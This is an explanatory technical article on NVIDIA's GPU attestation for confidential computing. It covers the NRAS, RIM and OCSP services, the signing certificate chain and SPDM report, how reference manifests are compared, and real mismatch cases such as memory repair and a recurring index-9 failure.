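# NVIDIA's GPU attestation services: remote verification, reference measurements and certificate revocation

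## GPU attestation and the services NVIDIA runs for it

GPU attestation uses signed measurements to prove to a remote party what hardware a graphics processor (GPU) has and what firmware it is running. NVIDIA has offered it since 2023 on data-center GPUs that support confidential computing, a set of hardware protections meant to keep a workload secret from whoever operates the machine. The company also runs three online services used in verification: the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service. Customers can run the verification code themselves, but it normally still fetches data from the RIM and OCSP services.

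Suppose a company wants to serve a language model it has trained from an H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, in someone else's data center. It encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) before uploading them and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The GPU can only compute on decrypted weights, so the rented machine has to request the key. The company must then decide whether to release it to a machine its staff have never seen.

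Software for making this decision already exists. In May 2026 Red Hat published a worked example in which a key server releases a secret only after both the CPU and the GPU pass their checks. The company OPAQUE has since proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying model weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

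### Confidential-computing mode and the hostile host

In its normal mode, an H100 gives the company no protection against the host operator, who runs the physical server and its hypervisor, the software that divides the server into virtual machines. Administrators on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. Confidential-computing mode prevents this by blocking the host from a protected region of GPU memory, disabling the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, and encrypting its PCIe traffic with a cipher that also detects tampering.

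Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested how well the H100 hides its registers. They read the whole 16 MB register space as an attacker on the host would, in about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those remaining registers do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to explain them.

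The GPU's protections would achieve little without protection for CPU memory. Weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU, and the driver that holds the keys for the PCIe traffic runs there too, so a host that could read it could get the weights without intercepting the traffic. NVIDIA therefore requires a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts against the host. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the CPU features that provide one as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably in the stronger version called SEV-SNP. The GPU cannot read the confidential VM's private memory directly, so the two exchange data through a shared area called the bounce buffer. The host can see this buffer, but it holds only encrypted data. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the link itself and do without the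 buffer if the CPU, firmware and driver support this.

Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA introduced on October 21, 2026, is an exception to the requirement for a confidential VM. It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers belonging to cloud providers and other third parties. A customer rents a bare-metal server whole, without a provider's hypervisor underneath. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻) mentions hardware isolation and cryptographic attestation among the product's protections in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA's documentation for Hopper and Blackwell attestation otherwise assumes a confidential VM.

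Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which an attacker, such as the host operator, can control the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, read its memory, and record or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. The attacker can also load different firmware onto the GPU board, move the GPU from one confidential VM to another, or remove it from its slot. Even perfect encryption does not protect the company if the device at the other end of the channel is a GPU with confidential mode switched off or a program imitating a GPU, so attestation is used to rule out those cases.

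NVIDIA leaves two kinds of attack out of scope. One is denial of service. An operator can always cut the power, which interrupts the company's service but does not expose its weights. The other is sophisticated physical attack, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. Simpler physical attacks remain in scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the example of an interposer, a device inserted into a PCIe or memory connection to record the data that crosses it.

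### Who checks what

The standard terms come from the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI across protected CPUs and GPUs, applies this architecture to Hopper. The *attester* is the device being checked, here the H100. It produces *evidence*, which consists of a signed report and the certificates needed to check the signature. The report contains *measurements*, which are hashes or recorded values of firmware components, hardware settings and device states. Each measurement that matters has a *reference value*, which is the value NVIDIA says a device in good order should report. The *verifier* is the software or service that compares the measurements with the reference values and gives a result. The *relying party* is whoever acts on that result, in this case the company with the key.

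A verifier can establish that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware matches what NVIDIA published. The company, as the relying party, decides whether that is good enough, and it might reasonably refuse a genuine GPU whose driver it considers too old.

In Red Hat's example, the key server passes all the evidence to an attestation service that the customer controls. That service checks the CPU evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NRAS. Its default policy doesn't require the customer to supply GPU reference values, so NVIDIA alone checks the GPU's measurements. Intel's attestation product, Trust Authority, similarly verifies the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. A customer who buys attestation from another company may therefore still depend on NVIDIA to verify the GPU.

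### Signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, computed so that any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The signature shows where a statement came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

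The verifier must also establish whose public key it has. It does this with a certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organization. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a self-signed root certificate. Since anyone can create a self-signed certificate, the verifier must already hold a trusted copy of the root. NVIDIA's driver supplies a root certificate along with the others, but Gu and colleagues observed that the verifier replaces it with a local copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain.

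Checking signatures alone doesn't protect against stolen keys or replayed reports. If someone steals a private key, signatures made with it are still valid, so the issuer needs a way to withdraw the certificate, which is called revocation. A host operator could also save a good report, change the GPU's firmware and then submit the old report. To prevent this, the relying party picks a fresh random value, called a nonce, and accepts only a report that includes it. The old report contains an old nonce, which the operator can't replace without invalidating the signature.

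### One attestation through the three services

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is the verifier that NVIDIA hosts. It receives a GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns the results in a signed attestation token. The service runs in the cloud, inside a secure enclave that is itself subject to attestation.

The RIM service hosts manifests, which are signed files of reference values. Each manifest covers one version of a driver's firmware or of a VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. NVIDIA generates the manifest when it builds that driver or VBIOS, and both NRAS and a customer's own verifier can fetch it.

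The OCSP service reports only whether a certificate that NVIDIA issued is valid, revoked or unknown. Verifiers use it to check the GPU's certificates and those used to verify the manifests' signatures.

The order of the checks can vary. Gu and colleagues traced them in a verifier running inside the confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, NRAS also compares evidence with manifests. When NRAS is the verifier, the company decides what to do with its key roughly as follows.

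1. The confidential VM asks the company's key server for the decryption key, and the key server replies with a nonce.
2. Software in the VM passes the nonce to the GPU and collects the GPU's evidence. It also collects evidence from the CPU about the VM itself, and sends everything to the key server.
3. The key server has the CPU evidence checked by a verifier for that CPU and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
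4. NRAS follows the GPU's certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks the OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
5. NRAS checks the signature on the report, reads off the driver and VBIOS versions, and requests the matching manifests from the RIM service. It checks the manifests' signatures and certificates as well, again with the help of the OCSP service.
6. NRAS compares the measurements in the report with the reference values in the manifests. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
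7. NRAS signs an attestation token with the results and returns it.
8. The key server checks the token's signature and nonce and applies the company's policy to the CPU and GPU results. If both satisfy the policy, it releases the key, and the VM decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The VM contains a second gate. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, can run only after attestation succeeds. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reports its result and the user then decides whether to move the GPU into its ready state. Whoever controls the software in the VM therefore controls this gate, which is one reason the company also needs the CPU's evidence. The key server is outside the rented machine, where the host operator cannot reach it.

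### Releases and supported devices

According to NVIDIA's *Releases* pages for the three services, NRAS became generally available for the H100 on July 29, 2023, the OCSP service opened the same day, and the RIM service followed on August 23. Confidential computing itself was still in early access at the time. The revision history of NVIDIA's white paper dates general access to February 2024.

On August 7, 2024, NRAS gained early-access support for checking multiple GPUs in one request, and for checking NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. A stable version came on October 22. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA says this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Decrypted data therefore crosses the switches, so the customer has as much reason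 to check them as the GPUs.

Blackwell support arrived on January 29, 2025. The procedure for a single GPU is identical to Hopper's, including the software calls, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. With several GPUs, Blackwell differs from Hopper because it encrypts NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights, prompts and generated text as protected all the way from CPU memory through PCIe and NVLink.

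A version 4 interface with more detailed results followed in April 2025. That August, all three services changed the format in which clients present their credentials, which broke compatibility with older client software. NVIDIA also announced that callers would need an API key from August 15. The latest entries on the three release pages date from that month. The terms of use dated September 4, 2026 allow free use for development and require a paid license for commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026).

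Hardware coverage has kept growing. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for confidential containers, a way of packaging applications to run inside confidential VMs, lists these GPUs:

| GPU | Generation | One GPU per VM | Several GPUs per VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | Hopper | Yes | No |
| HGX H100, HGX H200 | Hopper | Yes | Only in Protected PCIe mode |
| HGX B200, HGX B300 | Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
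| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Blackwell | Yes | No |

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the B300 is the newest addition, introduced in version 1.1.0 of that software design. Unlike the others, the RTX PRO 6000 keeps its memory outside the chip package, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the two. The RIM service now also carries manifests for network hardware. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 adapters and the BlueField-3 processor.

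For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A verifier must therefore check dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. NVIDIA put this problem on the program of the CC Summit (2026) in June.

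## The evidence a GPU signs

NVIDIA documents how to request and check a GPU's evidence, but says much less about how the chip produces it. Much of what outsiders know comes from Gu and colleagues, who reconstructed the process on an H100.

The GPU's firmware is closed, so the researchers worked from the CPU side. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel driver that controls the GPU and of nvTrust, a package that includes its verification tools. The researchers added code to the driver to record how it started the GPU's internal processors. They also intercepted the attestation functions in the driver and in nvTrust to obtain real reports and certificate chains. To study closed software such as the CUDA libraries, they substituted modified versions of the open libraries it relies on and watched its calls to them. They then compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents, which give more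 detail than its white papers but in broad legal language.

This method gives good evidence about anything that passes between the driver and the GPU, such as messages and certificates. It gives weaker evidence about steps entirely inside the chip, including key derivation and signing. For those, Gu and colleagues had to rely on the patents, public statements by engineers, and inference.

### Boot and the two device keys

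An H100 contains several small processors that run their own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and authenticates the firmware that loads next. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and answers the driver's requests. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles tasks specific to confidential computing, such as wiping protected memory.

This boot order comes from a reply in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller…*. Gu and colleagues attribute the reply to an NVIDIA engineer. Some boards have a separate chip, the external root of trust, which starts earlier and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, whose code is fixed at manufacture, then authenticates the same firmware again.

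The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, which places it in unprotected system memory and sends the FSP a message containing the firmware's address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware onto the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. That part then loads and verifies the rest. The host operator can alter the copy in system memory, but it would then fail the signature check. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. A measurement of that firmware should therefore still be accurate when a verifier asks for it hours after boot.

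Customers can't observe secure boot, and they can't learn from it which of NVIDIA's many signed firmware versions is running. To find out, they need a signed report, and the GPU needs a key to sign it.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable secret called the *device identity key* into fuses on each GPU. The GPU combines this key with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second key pair, the *attestation key*, and signs reports with the private half. If the measured firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key. Gu and colleagues place this derivation after the first part of the GSP's firmware loads, but they don't list which measurements go into the key.

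The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, so a firmware update that changes the attestation key shouldn't require a new certificate from NVIDIA.

Public accounts disagree about which processor signs the reports. According to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, the FSP handles attestation, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. According to the forum reply, the GSP does it, with one firmware partition handling the messages and another signing them. Gu and colleagues favor SEC2 but argue that the choice between it and the FSP doesn't affect security because the customer has to trust both anyway. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole, but someone assessing a firmware bug would still want to know whether the affected processor can reach the signing key.

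### Five certificates

The attestation key is useful to a verifier only if the verifier can connect it to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates that does this:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The GPU's own identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner authority |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA's model authority |
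| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's root authority |
| Root | Driver, then replaced with a local copy | Itself |

The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking reports. The device identity certificate identifies one particular chip as an NVIDIA GPU. The other three certificates belong to NVIDIA's certificate authorities, so the driver can supply them.

The verifier can safely accept the provisioner and model certificates from an untrusted driver because it checks them against the root. A forged provisioner certificate would need a signature that leads back to NVIDIA's root key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because there is no higher certificate to check it against. NVIDIA stores that copy in a file in the verifier software, so customers can rely on the chain only if they get the software from a trustworthy source.

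Gu and colleagues observed that the verifier requested the report only after this chain had passed its signature and revocation checks.

NVIDIA's verifiers also compare a firmware identifier in the certificate chain with one in the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists this comparison separately among the results the verifiers return. A mismatch would mean the certificate and the report refer to different firmware, even if both had valid signatures.

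### The SPDM exchange

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for requesting identities and measurements from hardware components. On the H100, the *requester*, which sends requests, is part of the kernel driver, and the *responder*, which answers them, runs on the GSP. NVIDIA uses the measurement response from SPDM 1.1 as its attestation report. The industry association DMTF maintains the standard, and its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.

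The first exchange happens while the GPU starts, in a sequence contained in NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a driver source file. The driver requests the protocol version and the GPU's capabilities, agrees on algorithms, fetches the certificates and then negotiates a shared secret. The code allows only one set of algorithms, with ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve and SHA-384 hashes. The two sides use the shared secret to derive the keys that protect their PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues count 44 of these keys.

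The driver doesn't check the certificates it fetches. In the 2024 version of the code, the function that should validate the chain always returns "true", with a comment assigning this check to the verifier. The driver can therefore open an encrypted session with a device whose certificates nobody has validated. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the GPU releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. The older driver code doesn't wait for that validation, so a customer shouldn't treat an encrypted link as proof that a genuine GPU is at the other end.

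The attestation report comes from a later exchange. Software in the confidential VM first passes a nonce to NVML, NVIDIA's management library. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives instructions for generating a nonce of 32 random bytes. According to a developer who traced the rest of the path in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVML forwards the request to the driver, which asks the GSP for signed measurements.

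The driver sends an SPDM GET_MEASUREMENTS request containing the nonce. The GPU returns a MEASUREMENTS response containing the measurement records, a block of manufacturer-defined data and the signature. The signature covers both messages, including the nonce in the request, so a verifier needs both messages to check it.

### Inside the report

Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in an H100's report. Each record contains the specification its measurement follows, the measurement's size, and the hash of a measured component, such as firmware or a configuration. According to a reply in the second forum thread, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver itself.

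NVIDIA publishes what individual records mean for its network adapters. For example, record 13 is a hash of the particular instance's hardware configuration, and record 14 gives the status of debug tokens. No comparable list is public for the GPU's 64 records, so an outsider comparing two reports can see that a record has changed but can't look up which component or setting it represents.

The report also contains *opaque data*, an SPDM field whose contents the manufacturer defines. NVIDIA uses it to identify the driver and VBIOS versions, which its verifier compares with those the system reports separately through NVML. In servers with several GPUs, the opaque data can include identifiers for the connections between a GPU and its NVSwitches.

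### What differs on Blackwell

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments only on Hopper. For Blackwell, the best public evidence about the report's format is NVIDIA's verifier code, which uses the same routine to read the opaque data from both generations.

Version 2.6.3 of NVIDIA's verifier uses the chip's name to find the correct driver manifest. For Blackwell and later GPUs, it reads the name from the report's opaque data. Hopper reports don't include the name, so the verifier fills in "GH100", the name of the Hopper chip.

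The same version added support for a field that gives the GPU's operating mode, which can be single-GPU passthrough, multi-GPU passthrough or Protected PCIe. If the verifier finds some GPUs in single-GPU mode and others in multi-GPU mode, it fails the whole set. This matters because customers who rely on Blackwell's multi-GPU mode to encrypt NVLink traffic need every GPU in the group to be in that mode. The field may not be exclusive to Blackwell, since the verifier looks for it based on the version of the opaque data, whatever the chip, and Protected PCIe is a Hopper mode. Google Cloud's format for submitting NVIDIA evidence distinguishes the same three modes.

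The boot process may also differ between Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues concluded from the driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, a job the FSP does on Hopper. However, an entry by Hubbard (2026) in *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/mctp.rs* describes newer Linux driver code that sends the FSP a boot message on both generations. Both findings can be true if Blackwell supports both routes, but the code doesn't show how the processors hand over control inside the chip.

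Trusted I/O, which lets a GPU read a confidential VM's private memory directly, would bring a larger change. Gu and colleagues write that the host starts the SPDM exchange when it assigns the GPU to a VM. A security manager that the CPU vendor's technology relies on then verifies the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM for a final decision. This would put another component between the GPU and the customer's verifier. Both generations still used bounce buffers with NVIDIA's driver 590, according to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, and the B200 in the *Benchmarking* study also used them with driver 595. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

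Several details of Blackwell's evidence remain publicly undocumented, including which processor signs the report, which firmware measurements go into the attestation key and what each measurement record represents. The *Benchmarking* study doesn't address these details because it took the security guarantees as given and measured only their effect on performance. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* page still defines its architecture check as passing when the GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", although NVIDIA's services now support Blackwell.

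### What the signature establishes

A verifier can use the certificates and the report to establish that the device is genuine, that the report is fresh and that the GPU reported these values. Any one of these checks can fail even if the other two pass.

A program imitating a GPU could create its own key and produce a valid signature over a report containing the correct nonce, but it would fail the certificate check because NVIDIA has not certified that key. This protection depends on the fused key staying secret. An attacker who extracted the key from a real GPU could sign reports as that GPU.

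A replayed report from a genuine GPU would pass the certificate and signature checks and fail only the nonce check. A matching nonce shows that the GPU signed the report after the relying party chose the nonce. It doesn't show the GPU's current state, because someone may have reset the GPU since it signed the report.

The host operator could also request a fresh report from a genuine GPU and edit one of its measurement records before passing the report to the verifier. The nonce and certificates would be correct, but the signature would no longer match the contents.

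A genuine GPU with an unsafe configuration passes all of these checks, because it reports the hash of that configuration accurately, includes the right nonce and signs the result with a certified key. To determine whether the configuration is safe, the verifier has to compare the hash with the value NVIDIA expects. *GPU Claims* lists the result of that comparison separately from the results for the certificates, nonce and signature.

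## Reference measurements and the RIM service

NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) take their general definition from the *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security. The standard defines a RIM as containing the structures that a verifier uses to compare actual values with expected ones. A RIM must also identify its creator and the component it describes, and protect its own integrity, for example with a digital signature. A verifier can therefore accept a RIM from a web server or a local disk, as long as it can check who signed it.

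NVIDIA's documentation sometimes expands the abbreviation as "Reference Integrity Measurements", and its tools call reference values "golden" values.

### What a GPU's manifests cover

A verifier needs two manifests for each GPU, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. According to NVIDIA, verifiers use them to check six kinds of component:

- static hardware configuration, meaning the parameters that define the GPU's baseline setup
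- the VBIOS and other firmware
- hardware initialization states, which the GPU captures as it boots
- runtime states and configurations while the GPU is operating
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed opaque data, which NVIDIA describes only as proprietary data structures

"Runtime states" doesn't include the customer's software, because NVIDIA writes the manifest when it builds a driver or VBIOS and can't include reference values for a model or program that a customer will run later.

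Despite its name, the driver manifest has no reference values for the kernel driver, which the GPU doesn't measure. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. They concluded that customers must check the kernel driver through the CPU's attestation, perhaps with Linux features such as IMA, which measures files, or dm-verity, which detects changes to a disk.

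### Requesting a manifest

The RIM service can list the identifiers of all its manifests or return the manifest for a given identifier. For example, `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` identifies the manifest for driver 535.104.05 on the GH100, the Hopper chip.

VBIOS identifiers are longer because they include details of the board. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives their pattern as board number, product variant and board ID, but published identifiers have four fields, as in `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001`. The last field appears to be the VBIOS version, which NVIDIA would normally write as 96.00.5E.00.01.

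Clients can get the list of RIM IDs without credentials and filter it by device type or file format, according to NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs*. A copy from April 2025, on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki alongside a review of the service, has entries for GPU drivers, VBIOSes, NVSwitch firmware and network-card firmware.

To fetch one manifest, a client sends a web request to the address `/v1/rim/` followed by the identifier. The service returns these fields:

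| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id` | The manifest's identifier |
| `rim` | The manifest itself, encoded as text |
| `sha256` | A hash for checking the download |
| `last_updated` | The date and time of the last update |
| `rim_format` | The file format |
| `request_id` | An identifier for this request |

The client decodes the `rim` field to recover the original file. NVIDIA's attestation software does this automatically, and NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives commands for doing it by hand. The hash in the response can reveal a damaged download, but only the signature inside the manifest protects against a false manifest, because anyone who could substitute one in the response could also substitute a matching hash.

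Even a genuine, unaltered GPU fails attestation if the service has no manifest for the version it is running, because the verifier has nothing to compare its measurements with. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that the service had no manifest for one H200 VBIOS version. The buyer checked the service and found a manifest for an apparently newer version, but the one in the report was still missing.

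The IETF review criticizes how the RIM service handles caching, the storing of responses for reuse. Web servers normally send headers that specify how long clients may reuse a response, but the RIM service omits these headers, so each client has to decide for itself. The service also puts the date of the last update in the response body instead of the standard header, where ordinary caching software would look for it.

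These remarks apply to both GPU and network-card manifests, since both come through the same interface. The harm is probably modest, because a manifest describes one fixed release and its signature protects a saved copy from tampering. But the `last_updated` field suggests that NVIDIA can change an entry after publication, and a customer who never refreshed a saved copy would miss the change.

### SWID files for GPUs

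All manifests for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the Software Identification (SWID) format, an XML-based format from an international standard for identifying installed software. The Trusted Computing Group adapted SWID for attestation by adding integrity requirements.

NVIDIA's sample file is for driver 590.16 on the GB100, a Blackwell chip. It begins with the creator's name, the product and the driver version. A list of measurement records follows, each with these fields:

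- `index` is the record's position, which corresponds to a position in the GPU's report.
- `active` determines whether the verifier should compare this record.
- `alternatives` is the number of allowed values.
- `Hash0` is the first allowed value. In the sample, each record has only one.
- `size` is the length of the value, here 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash.

Each record also has a name, but only a generic one such as "Measurement_0", so the manifest doesn't reveal what each record covers either.

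The file ends with a signature and four certificates. The signature covers everything in the file except the signature element, so changing the version number or deactivating a record would invalidate the signature. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier completes the certificate chain with its own copy of the root certificate for manifests. It then checks the signature with the certificate at the other end of the chain, the *RIM file certificate*.

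This chain is separate from the GPU's own, so an attacker who extracted a GPU's identity key could not use it to sign a manifest that approved different firmware.

### CoRIM files for network hardware

NVIDIA publishes manifests for its network devices in a newer format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which uses a compact binary encoding instead of XML. In April 2025 the ConnectX-7 was the only product with CoRIM manifests, but NVIDIA has since added manifests for its other network devices to the service. The files follow draft 06 of the IETF specification, and NVIDIA warns that the format may change once the IETF finalizes it.

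The IETF review's remaining criticisms apply only to the ConnectX-7 manifest it examines in detail. The main one is that the signer's certificate is hard to find. The manifest only links to it, in a field called `dependent-rims`, where a verifier would not normally look for it. The review recommends putting the full certificate chain in the signature's header, where standard software looks for it. GPU manifests don't have this problem because they contain their certificates.

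NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains how to use the link. The field also contains a hash of the certificate, so a client can confirm that it has downloaded the right one. The certificate belongs to a three-level chain, with a root authority at the top and below it a separate authority for each product. A verifier can validate these files, but it needs an extra download and code written for NVIDIA's arrangement.

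The review also found that the ConnectX-7 reference values don't include a product identifier. The product's name appears only in the identifiers of the surrounding file. Software that collected reference values from many manifests into one database would have to add its own identifiers to select the values for a particular product. The file also doesn't declare a profile, which would specify how NVIDIA uses the parts of the format that the standard leaves open.

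### How the verifier compares the values

The steps below start after the verifier has checked the signature on the GPU's report. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its verifiers return a separate result for most of these steps. Gu and colleagues observed the same process on an H100.

1. Read the driver and VBIOS versions from the report's opaque data.
2. Fetch the manifest for each version. If either is unavailable, attestation fails.
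3. Check that both files follow the SWID schema, a formal description of which elements a file may contain and how they fit together.
4. Follow each file's certificates up to the local root, and ask the OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
5. Check each file's signature with the public key in its RIM file certificate.
6. Check that the version in each file matches the version from the GPU. This catches a correctly signed manifest for the wrong release.
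7. Combine the active records from both manifests into one list. If both manifests have an active record at the same index, stop with an error.
8. Compare the GPU's measurement at each active index with the allowed values for that index. The record matches if the measurement equals any of them.
9. Return success only if every active record matches. Otherwise, return failure.

The conflict check in step 7 is necessary because the verifier treats each index as belonging to one manifest. If the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest both had a value for index 12, the verifier would have no rule for choosing between them. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats the conflict as a fault in the manifests, not as evidence against the GPU, and advises customers who see this error to try other driver or VBIOS versions and report the problem.

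The rule in steps 7 to 9 can be written compactly. Let D and V be the sets of active indices in the driver and VBIOS manifests. Let mᵢ be the GPU's measurement at index i, and let Aᵢ be the set of allowed values for that index. The comparison succeeds if and only if

D ∩ V = ∅, and mᵢ ∈ Aᵢ for every i in D ∪ V.

The value a GPU reports at an index outside both D and V doesn't affect the result. So although Gu and colleagues found 64 records in an H100's report, a pass doesn't necessarily mean that all 64 values matched.

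The following example is invented, and its hashes are shortened to four characters. The driver manifest has an active record at index 2, the VBIOS manifest has one at index 5, and neither has one at index 7.

| Index | Active in | Allowed values | GPU's measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Driver manifest | `a41c`, `7be0` | `7be0` | Match |
| 5 | VBIOS manifest | `93d8` | `1f62` | Mismatch |
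| 7 | Neither | None | `c205` | Ignored |

The measurement at index 2 matches the second of two allowed values, which is enough. The one at index 5 doesn't match, so the whole comparison fails. The difference between `93d8` and `1f62` doesn't show how much the measured data differs, because changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated hash. The mismatch could come from a harmless setting or malicious firmware.

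### When a mismatch is hard to explain

The GitHub user lripoll96 (2026) described a real case from early 2026 with the same pattern in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*. An H100 on Google Cloud passed attestation after a fresh start but failed after a reboot. The only mismatch was at index 9, which the verifier labeled "Firmware". The signature, certificate, nonce and version checks all passed.

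The mismatch occurred on February 19 and again on March 2, with the same expected and reported hashes both times. That makes random corruption unlikely and suggests that rebooting left the GPU in the same state each time. Further reboots didn't fix the mismatch, but stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again did. Neither the manifest nor the error output contained an explanation, so lripoll96 asked what index 9 represented and why a reboot would change it.

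NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, in the edition covering both its Python and C++ software, recommends responding to any mismatch by resetting the device, reloading the driver and attesting again. If the problem continues, it advises customers to stop using the device and tell the machine's owner. The guide's possible causes include incorrect settings, altered hardware or software, and malicious activity. Google Cloud doesn't let customers reset the GPU from inside the virtual machine, so lripoll96 couldn't follow the reset advice directly.

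### Memory repair and the 550 drivers

In another case, NVIDIA itself had changed the hardware. Hopper GPUs use HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory built into the chip package and divided into channels. To reduce customer returns, NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently turns off faulty channels by programming fuses on the GPU. The repair takes place during the diagnostics that precede a return, and the GPU can then operate normally.

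The GPU's measurements include its hardware configuration, so the repair changes them. In an advisory, NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs might fail attestation with drivers earlier than 550.127.05. It listed five affected versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. NVIDIA said these failures were not a security vulnerability and recommended upgrading to 550.127.05 or later.

The verifier makes the comparison using the manifest for the installed driver version, although the advisory attributes the failures to the drivers. NVIDIA therefore lists the affected versions by manifest identifier, such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.54.14`. This suggests that driver manifests contain reference values for the physical hardware as well as firmware. It also means a genuine GPU running approved firmware can fail because NVIDIA did not anticipate a legitimate change when it wrote the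 manifest.

NVIDIA suggests that customers refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that a failure has this harmless cause, but the advisory doesn't give the index of the affected record or the hash that a repaired GPU should report. A security team therefore can't use it to distinguish a repaired GPU from a tampered one. Upgrading the driver and attesting again is a better test. A repaired GPU should then pass, and one that still fails needs another explanation.

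A company that instead configured its key server to ignore mismatches on the older drivers would remove the protection altogether. An attacker could install one of those drivers on a modified GPU, and the key server would treat the resulting mismatch as a memory repair.

### Approved firmware with a known flaw

The verifier can also return a pass that a customer shouldn't rely on, even when the comparison works correctly. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the firmware that a particular driver release loads onto the GPU. The firmware hasn't changed, so every GPU running it still reports the same hash. The manifest still contains that hash under a valid signature, so the verifier reports success.

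The comparison shows that firmware is *approved*, meaning that it matches what NVIDIA released and listed in a manifest, but approved firmware can still have flaws that an attacker could exploit. These flaws are often discovered after approval, and the hash doesn't change when they are.

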